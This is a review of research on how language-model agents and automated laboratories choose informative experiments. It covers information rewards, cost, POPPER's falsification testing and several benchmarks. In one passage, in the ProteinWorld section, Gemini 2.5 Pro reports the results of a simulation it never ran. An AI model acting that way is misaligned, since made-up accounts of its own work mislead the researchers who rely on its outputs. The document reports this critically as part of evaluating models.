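Bertolazzi and colleagues also measured the share of each model's tests that were meant to confirm its hypothesis. Models with a higher share tended to solve fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.779 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). The share was 27.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without reasoning training.

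The correlation across models does not show that the choice of tests caused the difference, because stronger models might test more widely and solve more games for some other reason. But the pattern also appears within models. Confirming tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it solved and 50% in those it failed. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between the players. Its coefficients imply that a typical language model would solve about 88% of games if it never used confirming tests and about 10% if it used nothing else.

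The difficulty of the games could still explain some of this, since "artifact" was the hardest category and also had the most confirming tests. Each model labelled its own tests as confirming or not, so weaker models may have labelled theirs less accurately.

The games were also built to favour negative tests. The starting items always come from a narrower category than the answer, so a model's first hypothesis is usually too narrow, and only items outside that hypothesis can refute it. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge this and, like Klayman and Ha, don't treat negative tests as better in general. Their result shows how well models handle this kind of problem, but it isn't evidence that a designer should always try to refute a hypothesis.

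### What each reward would choose in these games

An information reward would also favor negative tests here, as long as the scorer gives the broader categories some probability. Suppose a model has seen three birds, and the scorer gives "bird" a probability of 60%, "vertebrate" 20% and "animal" 20%. Testing three more birds is worth nothing, because every category includes them. Testing three fish is worth 0.97 bits, and testing three insects is worth 0.72 bits. Three stones are also a negative test, but testing them is worth nothing because every category excludes them.

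Even if the scorer were 99% sure of "bird", testing the fish would still provide 0.08 bits of expected information. If the scorer gave the broader categories no probability, no test would provide any, as with the missing rivals discussed earlier.

A refutation reward would also favour the fish in the first case, since they have a 40% chance of refuting "bird", against 20% for the insects. The two rewards agree because a true hypothesis never fails here, as with programs checked against a reference. But as with ACE's tests, the EIG is highest when the chance of failure is one half.

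The rewards can therefore favor different tests once the hypothesis already looks doubtful. Suppose the probabilities are 20% for "bird", 30% for "vertebrate" and 50% for "animal". The fish now have an 80% chance of refuting "bird" but provide only 0.72 bits of expected information. The insects have a 50% chance of refuting it but provide 1 bit, because they separate "animal" from the other two categories.

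Models that refuted their hypotheses more often did not necessarily solve more games. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate of tests that conclusively refuted its hypothesis, at 59.2%. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, although only 49.5% of its tests conclusively refuted its hypothesis. In the games that GPT-5.2-Chat failed, its hypotheses more often overlapped the answer only partly. In 92% of its failed games, it suggested at least one rule about the words themselves, such as all the names starting with the same letter. Choosing better tests would not have been enough if the model never considered the right category.

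### Measuring the information in a model's experiments

FalsifyBench counts the tests that aim at refutation but does not measure how much information they provide. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this in simulations of ten scientific problems, such as tracking an infection through a population or working out how someone weighs a small reward now against a larger one later. An agent chooses up to ten experiments in a simulation, sees the results and then makes predictions.

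Because the researchers wrote the simulations, they could use the correct outcome model to calculate each experiment's EIG. They compared the agent's choice with the best of 100 randomly generated experiments and called the shortfall its *EI regret*. If the best random experiment has an EIG of 0.8 bits and the agent's choice has an EIG of 0.5 bits, the regret is 0.3 bits. This differs from the regret in PAIRED, which compares two learners.

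GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested and predicted well in several of the simulations. Qwen2.5-32B also predicted well in some simulations, but it had a higher regret. Choosing informative experiments and learning from the results seem to be partly separate skills, so a developer who scored a designer only on a proposer's final predictions could miss poor test choices.

More experiments did not always help. When GPT-4o had background information about the problem, its error in predicting a falcon population fell from 1.95 to −0.57 after ten experiments, but its error in predicting choices between immediate and delayed rewards rose from 0.32 to 0.87. Each figure is an average of five runs, on a scale where zero is the error from simply predicting the average. Gandhi and colleagues found that models often did better without background information, in some cases because the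 information led them to a strong assumption that they did not revise when the results contradicted it.

The benchmark leaves out cost, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show whether a model would choose a cheaper test over a slightly better one. Two of the ten simulations also use a language model to simulate human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a newer system, excludes these two because they reflect the language model's preferences rather than a mechanism that could be discovered.

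### When the results make no difference

A designer that does not revise its assumptions may not be using the results at all. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether an agent used its results by giving it false ones. The agent had to find genes that produce a particular effect when switched off. In each of five rounds it chose 128 genes from more than 18,000, and the researchers looked up the results in existing datasets. In one version, the agent received the real results after each round. In the other, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes, which left no useful information about which genes to try next.

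The table gives the average number of genes found with the desired effect, over five runs, for the five datasets.

| Model and feedback | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, real results | 39.4 | 44 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled results | 37 | 51 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real results | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
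| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled results | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42 | 33.8 | 57.6 |

Shuffling the results made little difference, and on average both models found slightly more genes with the shuffled results than with the real ones. The models' information about the genes came from their original training, not from the experiments. In the IL2 dataset, Claude found nearly 60 genes, while random choice would have found about 23.

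The results did contain information that an agent could have used. Gupta and colleagues gave two standard statistical methods the numerical descriptions of genes that the language model uses internally. With Llama's descriptions, the better of the two methods beat the Llama agent on four of the five datasets. On IL2 it found 147.8 genes, compared with the agent's 39.4. But neither method was reliably best. The method that found the most genes on IL2 found only 23 on IFNG, about half as many as the agent.

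The task rewards finding active genes rather than learning about them, so it doesn't directly test information seeking. The models in the table are from 2024, and newer ones may use feedback better. Shuffling the results would still be a useful check on a trained designer, because a designer that proposes the same tests after shuffled results as after real ones is ignoring the results. An information reward would give it some incentive to use them, since tests of settled questions earn little.

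### Comparing models with an exact calculation

To use a language model as the scorer, a developer needs to know whether it can update probabilities correctly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared several models with a program that applies Bayes's theorem exactly. In their main task, ProteinWorld, an experimenter chooses among six experiments to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the models the prior and the full outcome model, so they only have to calculate and can't rely on remembered facts about real proteins.

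Without reasoning, all five models tested made large errors. When they also chose the experiments, their final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than the exact program's. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B matched the exact program's performance throughout.

One example shows how such errors would distort an information reward. After a single measurement, the correct probabilities for the two remaining proteins were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and the correct figures with reasoning. Under the correct probabilities, a test that perfectly distinguishes the two proteins has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits. A scorer using the wrong probabilities would credit it with 0.94 bits, more than four times the correct amount.

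In a harder version of the task, the probabilities have no exact formula and must be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need to simulate but could not run code, and in one example it reported the results of a simulation it had never run. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was about 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave two proteins a probability of zero when the correct values were 16% and 26%. Wrongly assigning zero would be especially harmful in a scorer, because no later result can raise the hypothesis's probability above zero, and no test of it can earn an information reward. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and its probabilities were close to the true ones.

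Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models contradict themselves, for example by giving a set of exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. When they asked for each probability in a separate conversation, nearly every model broke each rule tested in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini did so in three of 30 cases and Gemma in one. A developer should therefore ask the scorer for all its probabilities together, or store them outside the model.

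Filbry and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may no longer need the fixed calculations that systems such as BED-LLM impose on them. But ProteinWorld gives the model the exact probability of each result for each protein. In a real laboratory, the scorer would have to estimate those probabilities, which is harder than the arithmetic.

### Information per cost in a benchmark

Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, score models' experiments by information per cost, with a budget gate. Their benchmark describes 30 invented research problems. In each one, a language model architecture has six new components and does better on some datasets, and the agent has to plan an experiment to find out which component is responsible. A plan says which components to remove and how many times to repeat each version of the experiment, from 2 to 12. This gives 693 possible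 plans. The cost of a plan is

C = 1 + 0.6 × (components removed) + 0.35 × (repeats)

and the budget is 4, 6 or 8 units. Removing all six components with nine repeats, for example, costs 7.75 units. The fixed charge of one unit plays the same role as the setup overhead described earlier.

A plan's score is its information per unit of cost, as a percentage of the highest value any plan within budget achieves. The budget limit can greatly affect a policy's score. For example, always removing all six components with five repeats costs 6.35 units, which only the largest budget covers, and this policy averages 15.2%.

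If the agent's answer leaves out details, a fixed program (the *executor*) fills them in. The benchmark then averages the scores of all the plans the executor might choose, counting any that are too expensive as zero. Arxidin and colleagues asked for four levels of detail, and the table gives the average scores.

| What the agent had to provide | DeepSeek, low effort | DeepSeek, maximum effort | Qwen3.8-27B, default effort | Qwen3.8-27B, low effort |
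|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an action | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| A target component | 25.4% | 25.3% | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| A complete plan | 76.9% | 74.2% | 61.0% | 53.3% |
| A complete plan and a prediction | 77.0% | 72.6% | 57.7% | 49.3% |

Asking for a complete plan raised the average score across the two effort settings from 13.4% to 75.6% for DeepSeek and from 13.4% to 57.2% for Qwen. Arxidin and colleagues report these as increases of 466% and 328%.

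Those increases reflect the executor's choices more than the models' skill. The first row is the same for every model because the executor chose all the details, and it used only small experiments with two or four repeats. Choosing at random among the plans within budget would have scored 44.3%. DeepSeek's complete plans score about 31 percentage points above that and Qwen's about 13, which are much smaller gains than the increases over the first row.

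A scorer should receive the complete design before it calculates a reward. When the researchers asked for a longer explanation but still read only the name of the action, the score stayed at about 13%. A complete plan on a single line scored as well as a longer answer. DeepSeek's maximum effort setting did not improve its plans, but asking Qwen to criticise and revise its first plan raised its score from 61.0% to 70.1%.

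The models produced a valid plan within budget for 715 of 720 requests for a complete plan, with or without a prediction. But the prompt included the cost formula, and every plan within budget was certain to run. So the models did not have to estimate a price or judge whether a laboratory could do the work, which are the harder parts of avoiding infeasible tests. They also could not propose an unfair test, because the benchmark fixed the outcome model.

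Arxidin and colleagues then checked whether people agree with the measure. They wrote 60 scenarios based on 29 published papers, each with four possible experiments, and asked 18 people who said they had graduate research experience to compare the experiments in pairs. Within each scenario, the average rank correlation between people's preferences and information per cost was 0.733. This agreement was fairly close, since two rankings of four experiments that differ only by a swap of two neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. People agreed even more closely with a panel of six small language models, at 0.824.

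The human evidence is weak. Each person judged eight scenarios, and each scenario had only two or three judges on average. All 18 sessions took place one after another on the same device. Each session had 48 comparisons and 12 attention checks. Twelve sessions took less than ten minutes, an average of less than ten seconds per question, including the time to read the scenarios.

The correlation shows that information per cost roughly matches some people's opinions about which experiments look worthwhile. Nobody carried out the proposed experiments, so it is unknown whether the highest-scoring ones would have identified the right component sooner. The costs are in abstract units rather than hours or money, and the researchers supplied the prior probabilities themselves.

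## Laboratories and discovery systems that choose their own tests

The experiments in these benchmarks were only described in writing or simulated. A few systems have chosen tests that a machine then ran on living cells or real data, and one of the oldest also counted the cost of each test.

### A robot that priced its experiments

*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes a "Robot Scientist" that a team at Aberystwyth in Wales built in the early 2000s to work out what genes do in brewer's yeast. The robot worked with mutant strains that each lacked one gene needed to make certain amino acids, so they could not grow on a basic medium. If adding a chemical restores growth, the chemical must enter the production chain after the step that the missing gene controls. Each hypothesis linked a gene to a reaction, and a logical model of the chain predicted which chemicals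 would let the mutant grow.

To choose a test, the robot estimated the total cost of finishing the investigation:

expected cost ≈ C + c̄ × (uncertainty expected to remain)

C is the price of the test, and c̄ is the average price of the other tests available. The uncertainty is the entropy of the surviving hypotheses, with each −log₂ p rounded up to a whole number. It approximates the number of yes-or-no tests remaining. The robot ran the test with the lowest total.

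Apart from the rounding, this is the net information reward. The uncertainty expected to remain is the current uncertainty minus the EIG, so the test with the lowest expected cost is the one with the highest

EIG − C/c̄

One bit is therefore worth the price of an average test, so a laboratory can convert between information and cost without anyone having to decide what knowledge is worth.

However, the rate depends on which other tests are available. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists the nine chemicals the robot could use. Eight have relative prices between 10 units (anthranilate) and 633 (shikimic acid), while phosphoenolpyruvate is priced at 9,375. The robot could add one or two chemicals at a time, which makes 45 possible tests per gene. If a test's price is the sum of its chemicals' prices, the average is about 2,100 units, and a test with shikimic acid alone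 costs the equivalent of 0.3 bits. Without phosphoenolpyruvate on the list, the average would fall to 270 units and the same test would cost more than 2 bits, but a yes-or-no test can yield at most 1 bit. Including a chemical that the robot would hardly ever buy therefore makes it much more willing to buy the others.

The menu also limited the robot to feasible tests, meaning those for which the laboratory had the chemicals. The pathway involves 22 chemicals, but the laboratory could supply only nine. For five of the eight genes studied, no available test could narrow the answer to a single reaction.

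### How much the robot saved

The team compared the robot's rule with choosing tests at random and with always choosing the cheapest remaining test. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (*Nature*, 2004) reports that the rule cut costs threefold relative to cheapest-first and a hundredfold relative to random choice. According to the science news site Hayadan, accuracy was 79.5% for the robot's rule, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice, and the hundredfold saving was in the cost of reaching 70% accuracy. The team also compared the robot with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture slides that quote the paper, the robot and the best human did not differ significantly in the number of rounds they needed.

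The hundredfold figure is largely due to one expensive chemical. A fifth of the possible tests use phosphoenolpyruvate, and if the chemicals' prices add up, it accounts for nearly 90% of the average cost of a random test. Just avoiding it would have made random choice about eight times cheaper.

Cheapest-first is harder to beat than random choice, and the evidence on whether the robot's rule saves money against it conflicts. The rule gave a threefold saving in the real laboratory, but in earlier simulations, reported in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001), cheapest-first spent less on chemicals. It was much slower, however, taking 10 days to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 4 for the robot's rule and 6 for random choice. The formula includes the cost of chemicals but not time, so a laboratory that also put a price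 on its robot's time might have preferred the robot's rule in both cases.

Real tests were also less informative than the formula implies. Under the formula, each result rules out every hypothesis that predicted otherwise, but King and colleagues put the noise in the robot's growth readings at about 25%, mostly from contamination. If that means one reading in four was wrong, a single reading could yield at most 0.19 bits instead of 1. Because of the noise, the laboratory also had to use part of its capacity for controls.

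### Later laboratories

The first robot only rediscovered known gene functions, but the team's next one, Adam, looked for new ones. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them without human direction, and that the researchers confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments. According to the OECD, Adam started more than 100 new experiments a day, each lasting days. The team also compared accuracy with experimental cost in a graph included in Aberystwyth University's *Figures for "The Automation of Science"*.

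Stephen Muggleton, who worked on the first robot's selection method, returned to the problem with larger models of metabolism in *Boolean Matrix Logic Programming for Active Learning of Gene Functions* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2025).

The news report *Will self driving robot labs replace biologists* covers a laboratory that OpenAI built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. It says that a language model, laboratory robots and human overseers tested more than 30,000 conditions in six months and brought the cost of protein production 40% below the previous record. That saving is in the cost of the product, not the cost of testing. The system was looking for a better recipe, so a test was worth running if it might find one, even if it settled no hypothesis.

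### Tests that try to refute "no effect"

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper. One language model agent designs tests and another carries them out by writing and running code on existing datasets. The designer is prompted to propose tests that are new, feasible with the available data and logically relevant to the hypothesis, and it isn't trained with a reward.

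POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, the claim that there is no effect. If the proposer says that a gene regulates an immune signal, POPPER looks for evidence against the claim that the gene has no such effect. A successful "falsification" therefore supports the proposer's hypothesis, and a developer who rewarded the designer for each one would be rewarding it for confirming hypotheses. When POPPER fails to refute the null, it treats the proposer's hypothesis as unvalidated, not refuted.

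The main danger in this arrangement is false confirmation, and POPPER guards against it in two ways. The first is a *relevance check*, in which another call to a language model judges whether the null hypothesis implies the narrower statement to be tested. If it does not, refuting the statement gives no evidence about the null, and the designer has to propose another test.

The second defence is a way of adding up evidence. Each test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the statement tested is true. POPPER converts this into an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most one when the null is true:

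e = κ p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest rate of false confirmation allowed. If α is 0.1, the product has to reach 10. Under the null hypothesis, the product, like each e-value, averages at most one, so its chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten, however many tests the agent runs and whenever it stops. Mayo's bound of 1/c for misleading evidence has the same form.

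One of the team's examples is about the gene ZAP70 and the production of the immune signal interleukin-2. Its figures match κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p).

| Test of ZAP70 | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Do its proteins bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity rise and fall with that of the pathway's genes? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also change the pathway's? | No result | – |
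| Do rare variants go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The fourth test takes the product past 10, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. The final product is half that of the three completed tests, which matches treating the missing result as a p-value of 1. If POPPER does treat it that way, an infeasible test makes acceptance harder, so a designer aiming for acceptances would have a reason to avoid such tests.

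### POPPER's error rates

Huang and colleagues measured false confirmations by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which destroys any real relationship between them. They set α at 0.1. Their hypotheses came from DiscoveryBench, a collection based on published research in several fields, and from two sets about genes that regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. The table gives averages over five runs. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that the system accepted.

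| Method | False confirmations: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| Standard combination of p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| A single agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

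The relevance check matters because without it, the system accepted about a third of the false hypotheses about immune signals. The check isn't perfect. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the null hypothesis, while human raters passed 77%.

Limiting false confirmations does not always maximise information. When half of the hypotheses are true, POPPER's verdict on an interleukin-2 hypothesis provides 0.22 bits with the relevance check and 0.26 bits without it, because the extra true hypotheses accepted without the check slightly outweigh the extra false ones. When only 5% are true, the verdict provides more information with the check (0.053 bits) than without it (0.047 bits). For interferon-gamma, the check increases the information even when half of the hypotheses are true. A laboratory that must avoid false leads may want to limit false confirmations as POPPER does,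 in addition to rewarding information.

The limit also doesn't guarantee that most accepted hypotheses are true. At the interleukin-2 rates, if half of the tested hypotheses were true, 88% of the accepted ones would be. If a language model supplied hypotheses in bulk and only 5% were true, that figure would fall to 27%. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false, to future work.

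The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the agents produce relevant tests and valid p-values. When the team ran POPPER with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses and 83.5% of the true ones. If true and false hypotheses are equally common, a verdict with those error rates provides about 0.004 bits of information, so acceptance was almost no evidence that a hypothesis was true. In the team's error analysis, the most common causes of failure were misread p-values (35.9%) and ineffective designs (28.1%).

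Shuffling the data also makes the test easier than real research, because it removes the misleading relationships that confounding produces, for example when two genes are both active in the same type of cell but neither affects the other. The measured error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often POPPER would wrongly accept such a relationship as causal.

Nine computational biologists, all with doctorates or working towards them, tried the interleukin-2 task. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, though with so few people only a large difference would have shown up. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

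*AIGS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Baby-AIGS, an earlier system with a separate agent for refutation. The system first improves a machine learning method over several rounds. Its "FalsificationAgent" then suggests which factors caused the improvement and checks each with an ablation experiment, which removes the factor and runs the method again. This can expose a false explanation, and the experiment takes only computing time. Liu and colleagues say the system produced meaningful findings in three tasks but did not match experienced researchers.

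### A reward for changing the model's mind

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) rewards a system for results that change how likely a language model rates a hypothesis to be true. The system receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and uses the result to decide which line of hypotheses to pursue. The reward guides this search but does not train the model.

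To measure belief, the system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the test result and then with it. Suppose it asks ten times in each round, and the model answers yes eight times before the test and once after. The system starts from a uniform prior and updates it with all the answers so far, so its average belief is (1 + 8)/(2 + 10), or 75%, before the test and (1 + 8 + 1)/(2 + 20), or 45%, after it. *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of belief. The search reward is 1 if the average belief crosses 50% and 0 otherwise, so this hypothesis earns a reward of 1. If the model had answered yes four times after the test, the average would have fallen only to 59%, and the reward would have been 0.

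The average of this divergence over the results that a consistent scorer expects equals the expected information gain (EIG). But AutoDiscovery calculates its reward from the actual result, so it can reward a test that overturns a confident belief, even though an EIG scorer would have given that test a low value in advance. AutoDiscovery therefore keeps part of the benefit of a refutation reward. Agarwal and colleagues found that more of the surprises went from belief to disbelief than the other way.

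A consistent scorer's probabilities imply few of these reversals. By the bound derived earlier, a hypothesis at 90% has at most a one in five chance of falling to 50% or below. That bound need not hold for a language model that simply answers the question again after seeing a result. If a search regularly overturns beliefs held at 90%, either the model was overconfident or the analyses are misleading.

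The reward is also the same whether the surprise came from a discovery or from a bug. In a sample of 175 experiments, annotators judged 98.6% valid and 98.0% of the code faithful to the plan, but the sample came from a single dataset and included unsurprising results. Suppose a search runs 500 experiments, of which 100 are surprising and 10 contain errors. If all 10 errors produce surprises, a tenth of the surprising results are wrong.

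The system can also reward repeated findings. It elicits the model's initial belief from the hypothesis alone, so a reworded version of a hypothesis that already produced a surprising result can score as surprising again. Agarwal and colleagues remove duplicates only after the search has finished. If the scorer updated its beliefs after each experiment, the reworded version would earn little reward.

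AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods with a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, and it did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. All the methods used the same reward, so this result favours AutoDiscovery's search method but doesn't show whether the reward is a good one.

A second experiment did change the reward. People with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects found 67% of the hypotheses surprising when the search rewarded changes of belief, compared with 11% when it rewarded the model's direct rating of its own surprise, 15% when it rewarded the model's rating of interest and 21% when it rewarded the model's rating of usefulness. But they gave the hypotheses from all four searches almost the same ratings for interest (0.73 to 0.76) and usefulness (0.78 to 0.80).

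### What to do when no hypothesis fits

Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* comes closest to rewarding tests for information. It keeps a list of candidate models of a system, each with a probability, and chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most, which approximates choosing the one with the highest EIG. The language model only suggests candidates. A separate program calculates the probabilities and chooses the tests, so neither step depends on the language model's own estimates.

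After an experiment, the program checks how well the best model predicts the new result or fits all the data so far. If the error is too large, it shows the language model the data and, where available, the current models and their errors, and asks for new candidates. It fits these to the data, compares them with the old ones and drops the least probable. The program can therefore add models when the true one isn't on its list, which a plain EIG calculation cannot do.

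For example, in one simulated enzyme reaction, the rate depended on an inhibitor and temperature as well as the main ingredient. The existing models fit the data poorly after 6 measurements and again after 15, so the program requested more models each time. One model from the second batch soon became the leading one, and the prediction error dropped sharply.

New candidates do not always help. The table compares the error after 15 measurements of three reactions with that of LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an equation-search program. On the benchmark, an error below 0.05 counts as a success.

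| True law of the reaction | Model Discovery Agent | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Standard enzyme law | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| With an inhibitor and temperature | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Power law | 0.115 | 0.018 |

In the third case, the agent settled on a law in which the rate levels off at high concentrations, while the true rate keeps rising.

Across the whole enzyme benchmark, the agent needed substantially fewer measurements than the other methods to reach a given accuracy. That comparison covers 115 of the 171 runs attempted, because the baseline could not be evaluated at every budget in the rest. *Model Discovery Agent* also reports some evidence that the agent's tests beat random ones.

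The agent's accuracy can depend heavily on its models, not just its tests. Two versions of the agent used the same ten recordings of a simulated nerve cell. The version that allowed for random behaviour inside the cell had an error of 0.38, and the version that did not had an error of 7.41, a difference that better tests could hardly have made up for.

The check for a poor fit can use only data the agent has collected, so the agent could still miss a hidden peak like the one in Cang's experiment. The agent also counts experiments but doesn't assign them a cost, and all of its results come from simulators, including virtual patients with diabetes.

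### When attempts at refutation are nearly free

Fa and Culjak make an economic case for trying to refute results. A programming agent can run its program to see whether it works, so each round of testing rules out bad versions. An agent that analyses existing data has no such check. It can change the sample, the statistical model or the outcome measure, and each change adds another plausible explanation. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own results, but doing so took time. An agent that can produce an analysis for almost nothing can just as easily produce a serious attempt to refute it, so researchers no longer have an excuse for leaving that step out. Fa and Culjak therefore want each result to come with the best available attempt to refute it, and they suggest that journals ask for analyses that reviewers' agents can rerun and try to refute.

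Their experiment with vitamin D and depression, in which two agents drew opposite conclusions from one health survey, supports part of this argument. It is weaker evidence of what agents do unprompted, because the instructions differed in more than the goal. They told the first agent to use the survey's weights and to adjust for income, education, body mass, smoking and other factors. They told the second to leave out the survey design, adjust for little more than age and sex, and consider restricting the sample to a subgroup. Each agent could also try a second defensible analysis if the first did not give the desired answer. The experiment shows that an agent will carry out either analysis and write a case for it, which is worrying for a reviewer who sees only one.

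When tests only reanalyze existing data, the cost term in a net information reward is close to zero, because each test is a program that is inexpensive to run. AutoDiscovery's 500 experiments per dataset were all programs. A developer can then run most of the plausible tests instead of training a designer to choose among them.

But attempts at refutation that take few resources still produce false alarms, and a false alarm becomes more likely with each attempt, as with Mayo's trialist who searched through subgroups. A falsification-first standard therefore needs a limit on false refutations, like POPPER's limit on false confirmations. Reversing POPPER's method, so that the claim itself is the null hypothesis, could provide this limit if the claim makes predictions definite enough to test. The standard should also require sufficiently precise tests, because the second agent's failure to find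 a link did not refute the first agent's result.

Reanalysis can't add information that the data lack. For example, repeatedly reanalyzing a single survey won't show whether low vitamin D contributes to depression or depressed people spend less time in the sun. Fa and Culjak accept this, and note that POPPER has so far worked only with static databases. They want to extend the same "near-zero-cost adversarial logic" to designing experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations.

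Running an experiment takes time and money, even if designing it takes almost none of either. The first Robot Scientist could run four experiments every 48 hours, each on a different gene. Aberystwyth University estimated that running all 360 short-listed experiments would take more than 180 days. At that rate, 500 experiments would take 250 days. Adam started 500 in less than a week, but with equipment that the team had expected to cost £450,000. In a physical laboratory, each refutation attempt takes the place of another test, so choosing between them still requires a rule that accounts for cost.

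Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary, because agents with access to automated laboratories will be able to run the decisive experiments themselves. They cite the OpenAI and Ginkgo laboratory, which shows that an agent can run many physical tests. But those tests were meant to improve a recipe, and neither their number nor the final saving shows that they were good at exposing false hypotheses.

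### Success without a comparison

To learn whether a rule for choosing tests works, a team has to compare it with another rule under the same conditions. The table shows how each system picks tests and what its developers compared it with.

| System | How it picks a test | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Scientist | Lowest expected cost of finishing | Random choice, cheapest-first, people |
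| POPPER | A prompt for new, feasible and relevant tests | Versions with parts removed, other agents, people |
| AutoDiscovery | A search rewarded for changes of belief | Other searches, other rewards |
| Model Discovery Agent | Approximate EIG | Random tests, tests chosen by a language model |

The Robot Scientist reached 79.5% accuracy with its selection rule and 73.9% when it ran the cheapest experiment first. The first figure alone would overstate the rule's contribution, which was less than 6 points. The rest came from the logical model, the robot and a well-chosen problem.

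Even without such a comparison, a report of one successful system can show that the equipment works and that the system proposes tests the laboratory can run. If someone independently repeats the key experiments, the report can also show that the system's conclusions hold, which is why the manual confirmation of Adam's results is valuable. Reports of failures are useful too, because a single clear case proves that a failure can happen.

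A record result does not show that the tests were well chosen, especially when there were many of them. If one in every 10,000 possible recipes would beat the previous record for protein production, a laboratory that tried 30,000 recipes at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
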